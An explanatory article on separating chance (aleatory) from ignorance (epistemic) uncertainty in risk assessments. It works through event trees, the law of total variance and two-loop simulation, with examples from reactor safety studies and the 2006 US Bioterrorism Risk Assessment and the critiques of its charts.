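# Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Risk Assessments of Deliberate Catastrophe

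## What is the difference between chance and ignorance in a risk estimate?

A risk assessment of a deliberate catastrophe, such as a terrorist attack with a disease agent, estimates how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm. The estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance, the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the analyst knew every quantity in the model. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's ignorance of a quantity that has a definite value. A dispute over how to handle them arose when outside reviewers examined the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), which the US Department of Homeland Security first completed in 2006. People who model the misuse of AI now face the same problem.

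A person has two dice. One is fair. The other is loaded so that one face comes up half the time and each of the other five a tenth of the time, but the person has no idea which face is favoured. The probability of a six on the first roll is 1/6 for both dice (for the loaded die, 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6). If both dice show a six, the probability of another six is still 1/6 for the fair die but rises to 3/10 for the loaded one, because the first six is evidence that six is the favoured face. A few hundred rolls would reveal the favoured face, but even then nobody could predict the next roll with certainty.

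"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Engineers may not know how often this happens, but they can find out by testing. Even with a good estimate of the rate, they cannot predict whether a false alarm will come today. If ignorance makes a decision hard, it may be worth waiting for more research or intelligence, whereas the main remedy for chance is a more reliable detector. Research can also increase epistemic uncertainty by turning up something that nobody had considered.

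### An invented attack in two steps

Suppose a group tries to build a weapon that releases a toxic agent outdoors. The weapon either works or fails. If it works, 1,000 people die if the wind carries the agent towards a crowd, and 100 die if the wind carries it away. An event tree is a diagram of these possibilities, with a fork at each step and a number of deaths at each end. The probability of taking one branch at a fork is called a branch probability.

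Suppose an analyst estimates from weather records that the probability of the bad wind is 0.2. Nobody keeps comparable records for home-made weapons. The analyst has two candidate values for the probability that the weapon works, 0.1 and 0.5, and finds them equally believable. This probability is a parameter, a fixed quantity in the model, written θ (theta). It has one value, but the analyst cannot tell which of the two it is. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the BTRA in 2008 warned in its glossary, the National Academies' *Lexicon*, against reading an interval around a parameter as if the parameter itself had a range of values.

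A risk curve gives the probability that harm exceeds each level. If Y is the number of deaths, the probability of any deaths is θ, and the probability of more than 100 is 0.2 × θ. θ has two possible values, so there are two curves, which together form a family of risk curves.

| | If θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any deaths | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability of more than 100 deaths | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

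The range from small to large harms along one curve reflects chance, and the difference between the two curves reflects ignorance.

The wind is not pure chance either, since somebody had to estimate the 0.2. More years of records would improve that estimate but leave the wind just as variable. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, likewise notes that data can improve the estimate of a distribution but cannot remove the variability. An article on structural engineering, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describes engineers who estimate wind loads on buildings as looking "with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

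### How reactor engineers came to separate the two

Much of this method comes from nuclear power. In the mid-1970s about 50 commercial reactors of the usual type were running in the United States, and none had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore had no accident record from which to calculate a risk. For the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead calculated the probabilities of accidents from the probabilities of the events that could lead to them. Each event tree began with a failure inside the plant and followed it through the success or failure of each safety system in turn. The team estimated the branch probabilities from data on pumps, pipes, valves and operator mistakes. It then combined the possible releases with weather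 records from reactor sites and census counts, for a total of 140,000 combinations.

The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it put the probability of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor killing that many. It plotted the risk from all 100 reactors as a single curve, which included the effect of weather, treated as chance. A note under the figure covered uncertainty about the curve's position, allowing for an error of a factor of 5 either way in the probabilities and a factor of 4 in the consequences.

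According to the NRC's own history of the period, the assurance in the summary "belied its underlying uncertainty". In 1977 the agency set up an outside review, the Lewis Committee. According to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the committee's major criticism concerned the uncertainty of the risk curves.

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two consultants, noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. The question clearly has a point, but it makes no sense if the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence. They resolved this by separating two meanings of "probability". They used "frequency" for how often an outcome would occur if one took the same course of action many times, and kept "probability" for a degree of belief. Since nobody has run the repetitions, the frequency is unknown, and the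 analyst can assign probabilities to its possible values. They called this "probability of frequency".

Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, but the fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses is uncertain, so describing it takes a probability curve over the possible fractions. Averaging over that curve gives the single number, but nobody can recover the curve from the number. For a risk, the same step produces a family of curves, which Kaplan and Garrick labelled by confidence. For any level of damage, the curve marked 0.90 gives a frequency that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency does not exceed.

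The NRC answered its critics in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, which reassessed five plants. One of the report's aims was to estimate uncertainty quantitatively, "in response to a principal criticism" of the 1975 study. Panels of experts supplied probability distributions for a number of key parameters. For the frequency of core damage, the NRC reported ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile that covered one to two orders of magnitude. The old note, with its factor of 5 either way, had allowed a 25-fold range, so the amount of admitted uncertainty may not have changed very much, although the two figures measure different things. But the uncertainty was now a result of the analysis, and the NRC could use it to identify questions that merited research.

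The National Academies cite a 1990 paper by George Apostolakis for the division of uncertainty into two types, but Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 article already contains the idea under other names. The distinction has since spread well beyond reactors. Earthquake specialists built a procedure for hazard analysis on treating the two types separately, and the National Academies judged in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that much if not most of the work in such an analysis would go into handling uncertainty. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and the event tree to AI, where they consider the uncertainty largely epistemic.

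### Six levels of treatment

Not every decision needs a family of curves. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels of sophistication, which analysts number from 0 to 5. The invented attack looks like this at each of them:

| Level | What the analyst reports | The invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | The group might build a working weapon |
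| 1 | A worst case | 1,000 deaths |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 100 deaths, leaving out anything less likely than 1 in 10 |
| 3 | A best estimate | 84 deaths on average, or none as the likeliest outcome |
| 4 | One risk curve | 0.30 for any deaths, 0.06 for more than 100 |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | 0.10 and 0.02, or else 0.50 and 0.10 |

Both answers at level 3 are legitimate "best estimates", so the phrase is ambiguous. Level 4 includes the full spread of outcomes but averages over the analyst's doubt about θ. A reader can see only at level 5 that the analyst was unsure whether the weapon usually fails or works half the time.

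### Why the boundary is a modelling choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, base the distinction on the modeller's view of the uncertainty. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Uncertainty about the wind or the quality of a weapon can therefore be aleatory for one modeller and epistemic for another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss can change category, because someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance.

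The wind in the invented attack can change category in the same way. Suppose the bad wind has a probability of 0.05 in summer and 0.35 in winter, which averages to the same 0.2. An analyst who adds the season to the tree has turned part of the chance into a question with an answer, namely when the group will strike. Another decade of the same records could not have done this. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the general rule: more data will not reduce aleatory uncertainty, but new predictors in a modified model can. (Whether the group's choice of season is itself chance or ignorance is a dispute of its own; the 2008 committee's glossary lists a terrorist's choice of agent as an example of epistemic probability.)

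Some uncertainty may count as chance under any model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that the split between chance and ignorance depends on the model for many practical sources of uncertainty, but argues that this view has clear limits in fundamental physics. The committee's glossary likewise separates a die, which is predictable in principle with enough information, from radioactive decay, which is essentially unpredictable. Hardly any branch in an attack tree depends on physics of that sort, so in practice the analyst decides where to stop refining. Fauriat (2026) makes this last point in nearly the same words in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review whose prose was, by the author's own account, written by a language model.

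However, the choice of label can affect the risk estimate. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence. For example, someone who treats the loaded die as if its loading were chosen at random before every roll will put the probability of two sixes in a row at 1/36. But the loading stays the same from roll to roll, so the correct probability is 1/6 × 3/10, or 1/20. An analyst can check whether a label matters by switching it and seeing whether the lessons for decision makers change, as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) did with a reactor-safety model.

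Fauriat adds a further kind, "frame" uncertainty, about whether the model has the right variables and categories. The error bars don't account for anything the analyst left out. The invented tree has no branch for an agent that spreads from person to person, and no value of θ makes up for that. Kaplan and Garrick had offered a partial remedy, which was to add a branch called "other" for every scenario that nobody has thought of and to estimate its probability starting from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. Fauriat would reply that adding the branch is one more choice of frame. Both points seem right. The branch at least forces the analyst to put a number on the gap, but the absence of such events so far is much better evidence about a reactor design with many years of operation than about attackers who have rarely tried.

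### Differences within a population

Variability across a population differs from both chance and ignorance, though it is easy to confuse with either. People differ in their resistance to a disease, and groups of attackers differ in skill. These differences are not ignorance, because they would exist even if someone had measured every member of the population. They involve chance only when someone or something picks a member at random.

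The values 0.1 and 0.5 could also describe two kinds of group, half of them clumsy and half skilled. In a hundred attempts by different groups, about 30 weapons would then work. If instead all groups share one value of θ and the analyst does not know which, either about 10 or about 50 would work, and hardly ever 30. For a single attempt by a group of unknown skill, the probability of success is 0.3 in both cases.

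The literature uses these terms loosely. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* describes aleatory uncertainty as variability, or random heterogeneity in a population, while the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) lists variability and heterogeneity separately from uncertainty about models and parameters. Kaplan and Garrick used a separate curve for variability across a population. To estimate how often a turbine trips at one power plant, they would first use the records of similar plants to work out how much plants differ. They would then take this "population variability curve" as their starting belief about the plant in question and update it with the plant's own record.

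## Why can one combined distribution mislead?

An analyst who averages over both chance and ignorance gets a single distribution of harm, the combined distribution, which statisticians call the predictive distribution. The averaging is legitimate and the result may be a good forecast, but very different situations can produce the same forecast and still call for different decisions.

Suppose attackers will make ten attempts at the same kind of attack. In world A, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the defenders know this. In world B, either every attempt will succeed or none can, because everything depends on whether the attackers' method works at all. Nobody knows whether it does, and the defenders put the probability that it works at 0.1. (Some analysts would refuse to give a number here and would report only a range.)

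The first attempt has a 10% chance of success in both worlds. Over all ten attempts, the worlds look like this:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one success | 65% | 10% |
| Probability of exactly one success | 39% | 0 |
| Probability of ten successes | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Variance of the number of successes | 0.9 | 9 |

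In A, the probability that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability of at least one success is about 65%. In B, if one attempt succeeds, all ten do. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is ten times as large in B.

If the defenders care only about the average number of successes, the two worlds are equally bad and the 10% figure is enough. Otherwise, it matters which world they are in. A country that could not tolerate even one success should prefer B. A health service that can cope with three successful attacks but not four would have enough capacity in A about 99% of the time. In B, that capacity would be either unnecessary or far too small.

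The defenders can also learn more from an attempt in B than in A. After one attempt in B, the probability that the next attempt will succeed becomes either 100% or zero. In A, the defenders already know the success rate, so the result of the first attempt doesn't change their estimate for the second.

Suppose a defence would stop every later attempt and costs 0.5, or half the damage from one successful attack. In either world, buying it at once is better than doing nothing and losing 1 on average. If the defenders in A wait to see the first attempt, they lose 0.1 on average and still have to buy the defence, for a total of 0.6. In B they need the defence only if the first attempt succeeds, so waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.15 on average. A conclusive laboratory test of the attackers' method would be better still in B, because the defenders could learn whether it works without suffering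 the first attack. They would buy the defence only if the method worked, at an average cost of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. This is 0.10 less than the cost of waiting, so they should pay up to 0.10 for the test, while the defenders in A should pay nothing for it.

### The law of total variance

A standard formula divides the variance into a part from chance and a part from ignorance. If Y is the harm and θ is the unknown parameter, then

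Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

Var(Y | θ) is the variance that chance would still produce if the analyst knew θ. The first term averages this variance over the possible values of θ. E[Y | θ], the conditional mean, is the average harm for a given value of θ. It already averages over chance outcomes, so it varies only because the analyst does not know θ. The second term measures this variation.

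In the example, Y is the number of successes and θ is the probability that an attempt succeeds. In A, θ is fixed at 0.1, so the conditional mean does not vary and the second term is zero. In B, θ is either 1 or 0. Once θ is known, the outcome of every attempt is certain, so the first term is zero, but the conditional mean for ten attempts is either 10 or 0.

| | From chance | From ignorance | Total variance |
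|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, world A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One attempt, world B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ten attempts, world A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ten attempts, world B | 0 | 9 | 9 |

For a single attempt, the totals are equal even though their origins are opposite. With ten times as many attempts, the part from chance grows tenfold and the part from ignorance grows a hundredfold, because good and bad luck in separate attempts partly cancel out, while an unknown that all the attempts share pushes them all in the same direction. The National Academies similarly warn that intelligence messages that seem to confirm one another may not be fully independent, in which case they can all be wrong for the same reason.

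Ignorance is rarely as extreme as in B. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives a milder example, an event that can happen at most once a year. If analysts know that its annual probability is 0.15, they should expect 3 events in 20 years, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.6. If they are unsure of the probability, and their beliefs about it have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10, they should still expect 3 events, but with a standard deviation of 2.5. Having at most one event and having seven or more both become more likely. Applying the law gives a variance of 6.35, of which 2.35 comes from chance and 4 from ignorance.

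Insurers use this division to decide how much weight to give a customer's own record. According to the encyclopedia article *Law of total variance*, actuaries call the part from chance the "expected value of process variance" and the part from ignorance the "variance of hypothetical means". The share of the total that comes from ignorance determines how much "credibility" the record gets. In the 20-year example this share is 63%. If 20 years passed without an event, the analysts should move their estimate 63% of the way from 0.15 to zero, which gives about 0.056. Analysts who had been certain of the 0.15 would not change their estimate.

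However, ignorance can matter even when it contributes only a small share of the variance. For the hypothetical weapon that works with probability 0.1 or 0.5, the variance of the number of deaths is about 55,300, and only 6% of it comes from not knowing θ. Most of the rest comes from the occasional outcome of 1,000 deaths. Yet not knowing θ leaves the probability of any deaths uncertain by a factor of five. Variance heavily weights rare extreme outcomes, so for catastrophes it is at best a rough guide to how much ignorance matters.

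### Two-loop simulation

Most attack models are too complicated to solve with a formula, so analysts simulate them. They must first decide what to estimate. In *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, Hoffman and Hammonds (1994) distinguished estimating a fixed but unknown value from estimating an unknown distribution. In worlds A and B, the success rate is a fixed value, while the number of successes has a distribution that depends on that rate.

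A two-loop simulation, also called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo, keeps them separate. Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, in *The mc2d package*, describe the procedure for software that they built for food-safety assessments. For the ten attempts it would run as follows:

1. Sort the inputs. The success rate θ is an unknown parameter and belongs in the outer loop. The results of the individual attempts are chance and belong in the inner loop.
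2. Draw one value of θ from the analyst's beliefs about it.
3. Hold that value fixed and simulate the ten attempts 1,000 times. Store the average number of successes and the fraction of runs with at least one, as one row of a table.
4. Return to step 2 and draw again, until the table has 500 rows.
5. Examine how the results differ from row to row.

In A, every row has a fraction of about 0.65, with slight differences because 1,000 runs are a finite sample. In B, about 50 rows have a fraction of exactly 1 and about 450 have exactly 0. Differences between rows reflect what the analyst does not know, and variation within a row reflects chance.

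Summarizing the rows still requires care. Pouillot and colleagues use the median of the rows as the best estimate and the 2.5th to 97.5th percentiles as the interval around it. In B this would give a best estimate of 0 and an interval from 0 to 1, although the average of the rows is 0.10.

A one-loop simulation draws θ, simulates the ten attempts once, records the number of successes and starts again. In B, about a tenth of the runs end with ten successes and the others with none. This is the correct combined distribution, but other situations produce it too. Suppose everyone knows that the method works, but only in a wind that blows on one night in ten, and the attackers make all ten attempts on the same night. A one-loop simulation gives the same results as in B, but a two-loop simulation gives 500 rows with fractions of about 0.10, because the wind is chance and belongs in the inner loop.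 After a successful night, another night of attacks has a 10% chance of success if the wind was responsible, but is certain to succeed in B. An analyst with only the one-loop results cannot tell which to expect.

Saving each drawn θ with its outcome would preserve part of this information. But if θ can take many values, the analyst has only one outcome for each value drawn and cannot tell how much outcomes vary by chance when θ is fixed.

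A small programming mistake can be worse than leaving out the second loop. If the program draws θ afresh for every attempt instead of once per run, the attempts in B become independent, which makes B the same as A. The estimated probability of at least one success then rises from 10% to 65%. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned about this error.

Analysts can also put the wrong variables in the outer loop. The University of Waterloo gives the example of a pipe that leaks once a crack has formed and grown through the wall. The time the crack takes to form and the speed at which it grows both vary by chance. When the analysts moved the time to form into the outer loop, they got very different upper and lower bounds on the probability of a leak than when they moved the growth speed there instead. The average was the same both times. The bounds showed only how sensitive the result was to the variable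 the analysts had moved. They did not measure confidence in the probability, because neither variable was an unknown parameter. Drawing the results of the attempts in the outer loop would be the same mistake in world A, and would produce rows of zeros and ones that make a known risk look unknown.

The boundary between chance and ignorance is partly a modelling choice, so bounds from a two-loop simulation mean little without a list of what went into each loop. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the European Food Safety Authority rates two-loop simulation above one-loop simulation for its treatment of uncertainty and variability, but considers that it needs a professional statistician and that non-specialists can understand the results but not the process.

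Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty gives an analyst some idea of whether more research would help. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) makes this case for risk analyses that rest on expert opinion. If decision makers can see how the results change with the unknown parameters, they can judge whether those parameters are worth studying further.

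### Two opposite errors

Analysts can mislead readers by combining aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in one distribution, or by showing only one kind when readers assume it covers both.

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* notes that many established methods reduce uncertainty to a single probability, and *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* finds that engineers still often mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in their calculations. The latter article gives the example of a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. If engineers know the average and variability of both load and strength, the probability of failure is 0.0027. If those four quantities are uncertain, the average probability of failure rises to 0.022, about eight times as high, because a minority of combinations with high failure probabilities raises the average.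 An engineer who sees only the 0.022 cannot tell that the 95% interval for the probability of failure runs from about 2 in 100 million to 0.16. The structure might be extremely safe or quite dangerous, and a few measurements could help to tell which.

The paper then added five invented measurements of load and of strength. Uncertainty about the probability of failure, measured relative to its average, fell by nearly two thirds. The new 95% interval, from 0.004 to 0.24, is wider in absolute terms than the old one, so the paper's description of the new intervals as narrower is true only in proportion. Research that reduces ignorance can also raise the estimated risk. Here, the measured loads averaged 31 rather than the 20 the engineers had assumed, so the data ruled out the most reassuring values and made failure look more likely.

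The BTRA made the opposite error. Its charts for senior officials showed an average damage and a spread for each of 28 biological agents. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), a memorandum for the committee, pointed out that the charts plotted only the conditional mean, E(Y | θ), which averages out chance. The spreads came from the experts' doubts about the branch probabilities. If the experts had been sure of every branch probability, each spread would have shrunk to a point, even though the damage from an attack would have remained unpredictable. Washburn guessed that officials would use the charts to identify agents with a small chance of very high damage. The spreads were too small for that purpose, especially for infectious diseases, whose outcomes vary most.

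For the invented weapon, the conditional mean is 28 deaths if θ is 0.1 and 140 if θ is 0.5. A chart of these means would run from 28 to 140, but an actual attack would kill nobody, 100 people or 1,000. In world A, the same kind of chart would show a single point at one success, as if the defenders knew the outcome in advance.

An assessment can also leave out ignorance and show only chance. If the defenders in B adopted their most likely assumption, that the method cannot work, their risk curve would be zero everywhere. The *Reactor Safety Study* did this to a lesser degree by drawing a single curve with a note about possible error.

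The conditional mean can be worth calculating on its own, for example to decide what to research. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) compares three designs for a protective system against an uncertain load and averages out the load before ranking the inputs by importance. Chance variation in the load isn't worth ranking as a research subject, but the engineers' uncertainty about the average load is. The BTRA's charts would have suited a similar purpose, such as choosing which branch probabilities to study. The spread in such charts misleads readers when they treat it as the range of possible harm.

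Experts seem prone to this confusion too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the estimate, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could significantly overestimate the effects of treatments, while those whose charts showed both answered more accurately. An average can be estimated very precisely even when individual patients differ widely, and readers can easily mistake that precision for predictability. The experiments did not involve attack risks, but officials reading the BTRA's charts had to avoid much the same confusion.

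## What did the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment calculate?

The BTRA began with Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, which George W. Bush signed in 2004. It called for regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide spending on research, planning and preparedness. The first was due by January 2006, according to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). (Steven Bennett managed the BTRA programme, so this is partly DHS's own account.) DHS compared three methods in early 2005 and chose probabilistic risk analysis, the event-tree approach that reactor engineers had developed. According to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio, completed the work in nine months, and DHS sent it to the White House on January 31, 2006.

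According to the summary of the National Research Council's 2008 review, officials asked for groups of agents ranked by risk. They planned to use the ranking to find gaps in the country's defences and to shift investment. DHS also expected health officials to consult the results when choosing which medical countermeasures to develop, and intelligence officials to do so when deciding what information to seek.

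The assessment is classified. Outsiders know it mainly from the committee's review and from *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), which DHS wrote in reply after reading a draft of the review. According to that reply, DHS commissioned the review in 2006. DHS and the committee disagree on many points, and the review gives more than one account of what the main chart shows.

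### An event tree with 17 stages

The third chapter of the National Academies' review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, gives the fullest public description of the assessment. The tree covered 28 biological agents and had 17 stages, from a group's first step towards an attack to the attack's detection. The authorities might notice or stop the attack at five of the stages, and the outcome depended on the attackers at the other twelve. The analysts also assigned probabilities to the attackers' choices, which became one of the main points of dispute.

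Each path through the tree was a scenario. The probability of a typical scenario might be about one in ten billion, but its harm might be tens of thousands of deaths or more. Multiplying the two gives that scenario's contribution to the average number of deaths. Each contribution is small, but there were a great many scenarios. In a briefing to the committee, attached to DHS's reply (DHS 2008), Battelle counted more than 35 million for anthrax alone, of which about 870,000 were not interdicted and had a probability above zero. The committee took a much lower figure from the classified report, 192,928 for the agent with the largest tree, and neither document explains the difference.

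For each of the 28 agents, the analysts set the probability that the attackers choose it to 1 and solved the rest of the tree. They then combined the 28 sets of results, weighting each by the probability that the attackers choose that agent.

### Doubt about the branch probabilities

The analysts gave each branch a distribution over possible probabilities, rather than a single probability, to represent the experts' ignorance of the true value. Most of the experts came from Battelle, though intelligence analysts also contributed.

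The probabilities at a fork have to add up to 1, so the analysts could not draw each of them independently. DHS says the program drew them in sequence instead. If a fork had three branches with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the program would first draw a probability for the first branch from a distribution with an average of 0.5. It would then draw the second branch's share of the remainder from a distribution with an average of 0.6 (because 0.3 is 60% of the remaining 0.5) and give the rest to the third. If the two draws were 0.4 and 0.7, the branches would get probabilities of 0.4, 0.42 and 0.18.

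The experts supplied averages, but only sometimes a range around them. Where they gave no range, the analysts set the variance roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expert's average, and made it as large as it could be while the distribution kept a single peak. DHS told the committee that it rarely had enough information to set the variance from the experts' answers, and that this rule erred towards too much spread. A good part of the "ignorance" in the BTRA therefore seems to have come from a formula rather than from doubt the experts expressed. Elsewhere in the same attachments, DHS writes that the experts' distributions were typically quite wide and that it had an obligation to report this. Both statements may be true of different experts, but it is hard to tell from the public documents how much of the spread came from the formula and how much from the experts.

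For every agent, the program then drew 500 complete sets of branch probabilities. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the distribution of each input into 500 slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice, so the sample always includes the extremes of every input. Each set gave one version of the tree. In the notation of the earlier sections, each set is one value of θ and contains thousands of numbers.

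### The number of deaths

A separate set of models estimated the harm at the end of each scenario by multiplying several factors, each with its own distribution. The analysts drew 1,000 values for each consequence distribution and stored them as a histogram whose bins each covered a tenfold range, so 1,100 deaths and 9,000 deaths fell into the same bin. They needed nearly 140,000 histograms for anthrax, far fewer than the number of scenarios, because only 11 of the 17 stages affected the harm.

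The program calculated a risk curve for each of the 500 versions of the tree. For each version, it weighted each histogram by the probability of its scenario and added up the results.

This resembles the two-loop simulation described earlier, with branch probabilities in the outer loop and harm in the inner one, except that the analysts seem to have drawn the histograms only once and reused them for all 500 trees. Wilson and Pollock understood the procedure this way in *Computational Example Illustrating the Replacement of a Joint Distribution of Arc Probabilities*, which is Appendix C of the review. Stephen Pollock sat on the review committee. For anthrax, reusing the histograms would have cut the number of draws from 70 billion to 140 million (140,000 histograms of 1,000 draws each).

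The drawback was that doubt about the consequence factors could not make one curve differ from another. Some of those factors, such as the weather, vary by chance. Others, such as the average dose of an agent that infects a person, have a definite value that nobody knows well. The National Academies' chapter reports that the experts gave their opinions on the factors as probability distributions, which the analysts fed into the simulation. The most natural reading is that the 1,000 draws mixed chance with the experts' ignorance, but the committee does not say so outright and had no details of how the analysts ran the simulation. Battelle's briefings describe the same distributions as capturing "variability" and list the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty among the main features of the method.

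For example, the invented weapon from the first section kills an average of either 28 or 140 people, depending on θ. Suppose the analyst is also unsure how potent the agent is, and that all the death tolls should be multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability.

| Where the analyst samples the doubt about potency | Possible average deaths | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Together with chance, in the histogram | 28 or 140 | 84 |
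| Separately, with the branch probabilities | 14, 42, 70 or 210 | 84 |

The overall average is the same in both cases, but the range of possible averages includes the uncertainty about potency only in the second, where the range widens from a factor of 5 to a factor of 15.

The analysts knew about the gap. The committee quotes a 2007 Battelle presentation: "Consequence uncertainty was omitted due to the overwhelming processing requirements." But according to an earlier presentation by the same speaker, among the documents that DHS attached, the analysts did calculate consequence uncertainty for "some agents" by multiplying one input by an extra uncertain factor. Perhaps they did so for a few agents and left it out of the main results. For the 2008 assessment, they planned to draw the important parameters, including the infectious dose, in the same sample as the branch probabilities and to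 recalculate the harm for each draw. This would move the assessment from the first row of the table above to the second. They also planned to replace the single computer used in 2006 with a cluster.

### The main chart

The BTRA's main product was a chart with 28 vertical lines, one for each agent. A dot on each line marked the mean number of deaths, and two ticks marked the 5th and 95th percentiles. The scale was logarithmic, so each step up meant ten times the risk.

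The chart's scale had no units. For each agent, the analysts multiplied the average harm from its use by the probability that attackers would use it. They added up the 28 results and divided every figure by the total, so the dots summed to 1. The classified report, in a passage that DHS quotes, attributes this choice to the "inherent uncertainties in bioterrorism risk analysis". According to the committee, the report did not give the total, so readers could not convert the results back into deaths. Three agents that would kill 60, 30 and 10 people on average would have dots at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so would three agents that would kill 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. DHS answered that its customers at the White House and in its own offices had wanted relative risk.

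Dividing by the mean total can put an agent's upper tick above 1, even though the dots for all agents add up to 1. Suppose there are only two agents. The first carries the risk of the original invented weapon, an average of either 28 or 140 deaths, and the second carries an average of 16 deaths, with no uncertainty about that average. The mean total is 84 + 16, or 100, so the first agent's dot is at 0.84 and its ticks are at 0.28 and 1.40. The upper tick means that this agent might carry more risk than the average estimate for both agents together.

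In 2006, Nancy McMillan, a statistician at Battelle, discussed an alternative with Pollock by email, in which the analysts would calculate each agent's share of the total separately for every sampled tree. In the example, the first agent's share would be 28/44 or 140/156, so its ticks would be at 0.64 and 0.90. No share can exceed 1, and DHS says that it adopted this method for 2008. However, the range shrinks from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.4. If one agent accounts for most of the total, its share hardly changes even when its risk does, so the range of shares can be narrow even when the analysts are very uncertain about how many people would die.

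According to DHS, the ticks helped analysts judge which agents really differed in risk, so that they could sort them into tiers instead of ranking them from 1 to 28. Washburn had guessed that officials would instead look in the chart for rare disasters. A range that leaves out chance is a sensible choice for comparing average risks, although overlapping ranges do not always mean that the order is in doubt. Suppose one agent averages 28 or 140 deaths, depending on the sampled tree, and another always averages exactly half as many. Their ranges overlap between 28 and 70, yet the first agent is worse in every sampled tree.

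The report had other material for officials who cared about extreme outcomes. The analysts made a separate ranking for high-fatality events, dropping all outcomes below a certain number of deaths. The first figure in the results chapter was a family of risk curves. A simpler ranking, which scored the agents on several criteria without an event tree, confirmed 75% to 80% of the main prioritisation by DHS's count.

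### Three accounts of the percentiles

The review describes how the analysts calculated the 5th and 95th percentiles in three places, and the descriptions do not plainly agree.

According to Chapter 3, the ticks show percentiles of "expected fatalities", which suggests that the analysts had already averaged over chance. But in the chapter's step-by-step account, they computed the average and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the consequences for each of the 500 trees. The committee says that the sampling behind these figures represents aleatory uncertainty, so percentiles within a single tree would measure chance. There would also be 500 pairs of percentiles for each agent, and the chapter does not explain how the analysts reduced these to one pair of ticks.

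In Appendix C, Wilson and Pollock describe the calculations "as we understand it". They write that the analysts averaged the 500 risk curves into one and read percentiles from it, which would be percentiles of the combined distribution. They add that the analysts also calculated percentiles across the set of curves, which would show how unsure the analysts were of each point on the curve.

In Appendix I, Washburn interprets the percentiles as those of the conditional mean, E(Y | θ), calculated once for each tree, so they exclude variation due to chance.

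For the original invented weapon, with no doubt about potency, the accounts would give these results:

| Account | What the percentiles describe | Invented weapon, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3, step-by-step account | Deaths within one tree | 0 to 100 deaths if θ = 0.1, 0 to 1,000 if θ = 0.5 |
| Appendix C, averaged curve | Deaths in the combined distribution | 0 to 1,000 deaths |
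| Appendix C, set of curves | The probability of a given number of deaths | 0.02 to 0.10 for 1,000 deaths |
| Appendix I | Average deaths, from tree to tree | 28 to 140 deaths |

The dot would be at 84 in every case, before normalisation.

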